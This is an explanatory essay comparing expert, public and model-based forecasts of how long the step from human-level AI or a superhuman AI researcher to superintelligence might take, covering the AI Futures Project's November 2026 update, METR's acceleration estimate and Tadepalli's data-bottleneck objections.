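Each run of a forecasting model produces a date for every milestone, so each lag stays paired with the dates it came from. But these pairs are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, and there may be no survey respondent who holds the same combination of views.

The lag in this model starts earlier than the one in ESPAI, because a superhuman AI researcher might be unable to wire a house, or even draft a contract as well as a good lawyer. The model's next milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. This is closer to ESPAI's HLMI, although HLMI also includes manual tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers.

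The group's forecasts changed sharply in November 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

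These forecasts imply a short lag between the two milestones. AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything is also better at AI research, so it shouldn't arrive before the superhuman AI researcher does. Then

P(top-expert AI by end of 2027 | AI researcher by end of 2027) = P(top-expert AI by end of 2027) / P(AI researcher by end of 2027)

The right-hand side is at least 35% even if the AI researcher is certain to arrive by then, so even the most cautious modeler sees at least a 35% chance of getting from one milestone to the other in at most a little over a year. Getting from there to superintelligence is a further step. The post also mentions a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, provided that better software can sustain the feedback without more chips.

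Lifland and colleagues got a new date for the AI researcher by using only the runs of the existing model that matched METR's estimate. The median of those runs was February 2027. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which ignored any further speed-up from automation, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The February date may be unreliable. Before the METR report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November 2026, so the filter discarded more than 96% of the runs. An unlikely event may have happened, or the model may have been wrong. If the model was wrong, the few runs that matched in November may be poor guides to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion.

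AI Futures Project's forecast dates have also moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier work, which had described a possible takeoff in 2027. The group stressed in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it could not confidently predict a specific year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, reports only slightly shorter timelines. Three months later, the forecast had moved back to 2027.

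The assumption about a slowdown matters as much as the modeling. Suppose someone accepts a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 if nobody slows down, but sees a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out. Her overall probability should be 60% × 50%, or 30%. Someone answering a date question would normally account for a possible slowdown without being told to. Lifland and colleagues argue for an industry-wide pause, so their forecast describes what they expect if companies ignore their advice.

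### The case against a short lag

Karthik Tadepalli wrote a largely favorable explanation of METR's report, but argued two weeks later that people were reading too much into it. Tadepalli's most important objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is that METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. People who expect a long lag can fully accept that result. They think the hard part is getting from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in everything else, because that step depends on things outside AI companies, such as data from other fields.

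An AI researcher can run an experiment on a company's own computers and see the result in hours or days. It may take years to find out whether a treatment plan, a criminal sentence or a way of teaching children worked well, and faster AI research doesn't shorten that wait.

Suppose that getting from automated AI research to expert-level performance in every field would take ten years at the pace before automation, six for research and four for collecting data. If AI makes the research ten times faster but data collection takes as long as before, the total falls to 4.6 years. A hundredfold speed-up in research would save only about another half a year. If all ten years were research, a tenfold speed-up would reduce them to one.

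The main reply is that better research could reduce the need for data. AI might find methods that learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Companies can also collect data from many professions at once, without waiting for AI research to be automated. It is hard to say who is right, and Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but has not examined it closely enough to take a firm position. Running the AI Futures Project's simulation more times wouldn't settle this because, by Tadepalli's account, the simulation models the step as just another milestone in AI research.

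However, much of this disagreement is about the period before HLMI, the point from which ESPAI counts the lag. By the time machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, somebody must have collected the data or found a way to do without it. A person could therefore expect several years of slow progress after AI research is automated and still give superintelligence a 90% chance within 30 years of HLMI.

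Tadepalli's other objections are mostly about how soon AI research will be automated. Anthropic may have progressed faster partly because it gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. In informal polls, its staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster, but Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. OpenAI researchers' answers about what they would give up for the latest AI imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. If these objections are right, the superhuman AI researcher will come later than 2027, but we learn little about how long superintelligence would take after that.

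### Where the results clash

The results are hard to reconcile even after allowing for the different milestones.

| People or model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI 2023) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines vastly better or cheaper at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| US public (2023) | Human-level AI, undefined | Superintelligence, undefined | Both medians 5 years away |
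| Metaculus forecasters (October 2025) | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | Median of 32.6 months |
| Security practitioners (2026) | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Significantly surpasses humans in all domains | Median gap of 5 years |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | At least 35% by the end of 2027, with no deliberate slowdown |

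AI researchers gave the most cautious answers in the table, although the lag they were asked about starts at the most demanding milestone. They were also the only group to answer the lag question in the form used by Müller and Bostrom. That form may have lowered their answers, but they also answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress.

The dates for human-level AI differ even more. The combined answers from the 2026 expert panel give AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. The AI Futures Project gives a milestone that is harder in most respects a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's forecasts are from six months earlier and include the risk of a slowdown, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of more than a decade.

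Recent events favor the faster forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The panel also forecast the length of software tasks, measured in human expert time, that AI could complete with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and that a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

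This record is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier. It is much weaker evidence about the lag, because a person can underestimate progress toward human level and still be right about what happens afterwards. The AI Futures Project's model also underestimated progress in 2026, so it doesn't have a good record on the acceleration that its forecast now depends on.

A date question suits a government deciding how soon to prepare, because the answer includes doubts about human-level AI, the lag and the chance of a war or a ban. A single date doesn't show which of these made it late, but a second date from the same person helps, as in the security survey. The lag question is better for comparing views about speed, provided that people measure the lag from the same point. A simulation is most useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies, including which early dates go with which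 lags.

Nobody can yet score these forecasts of the lag, because none of the clearly defined starting points in the table has been reached, except possibly Metaculus's weak AGI.
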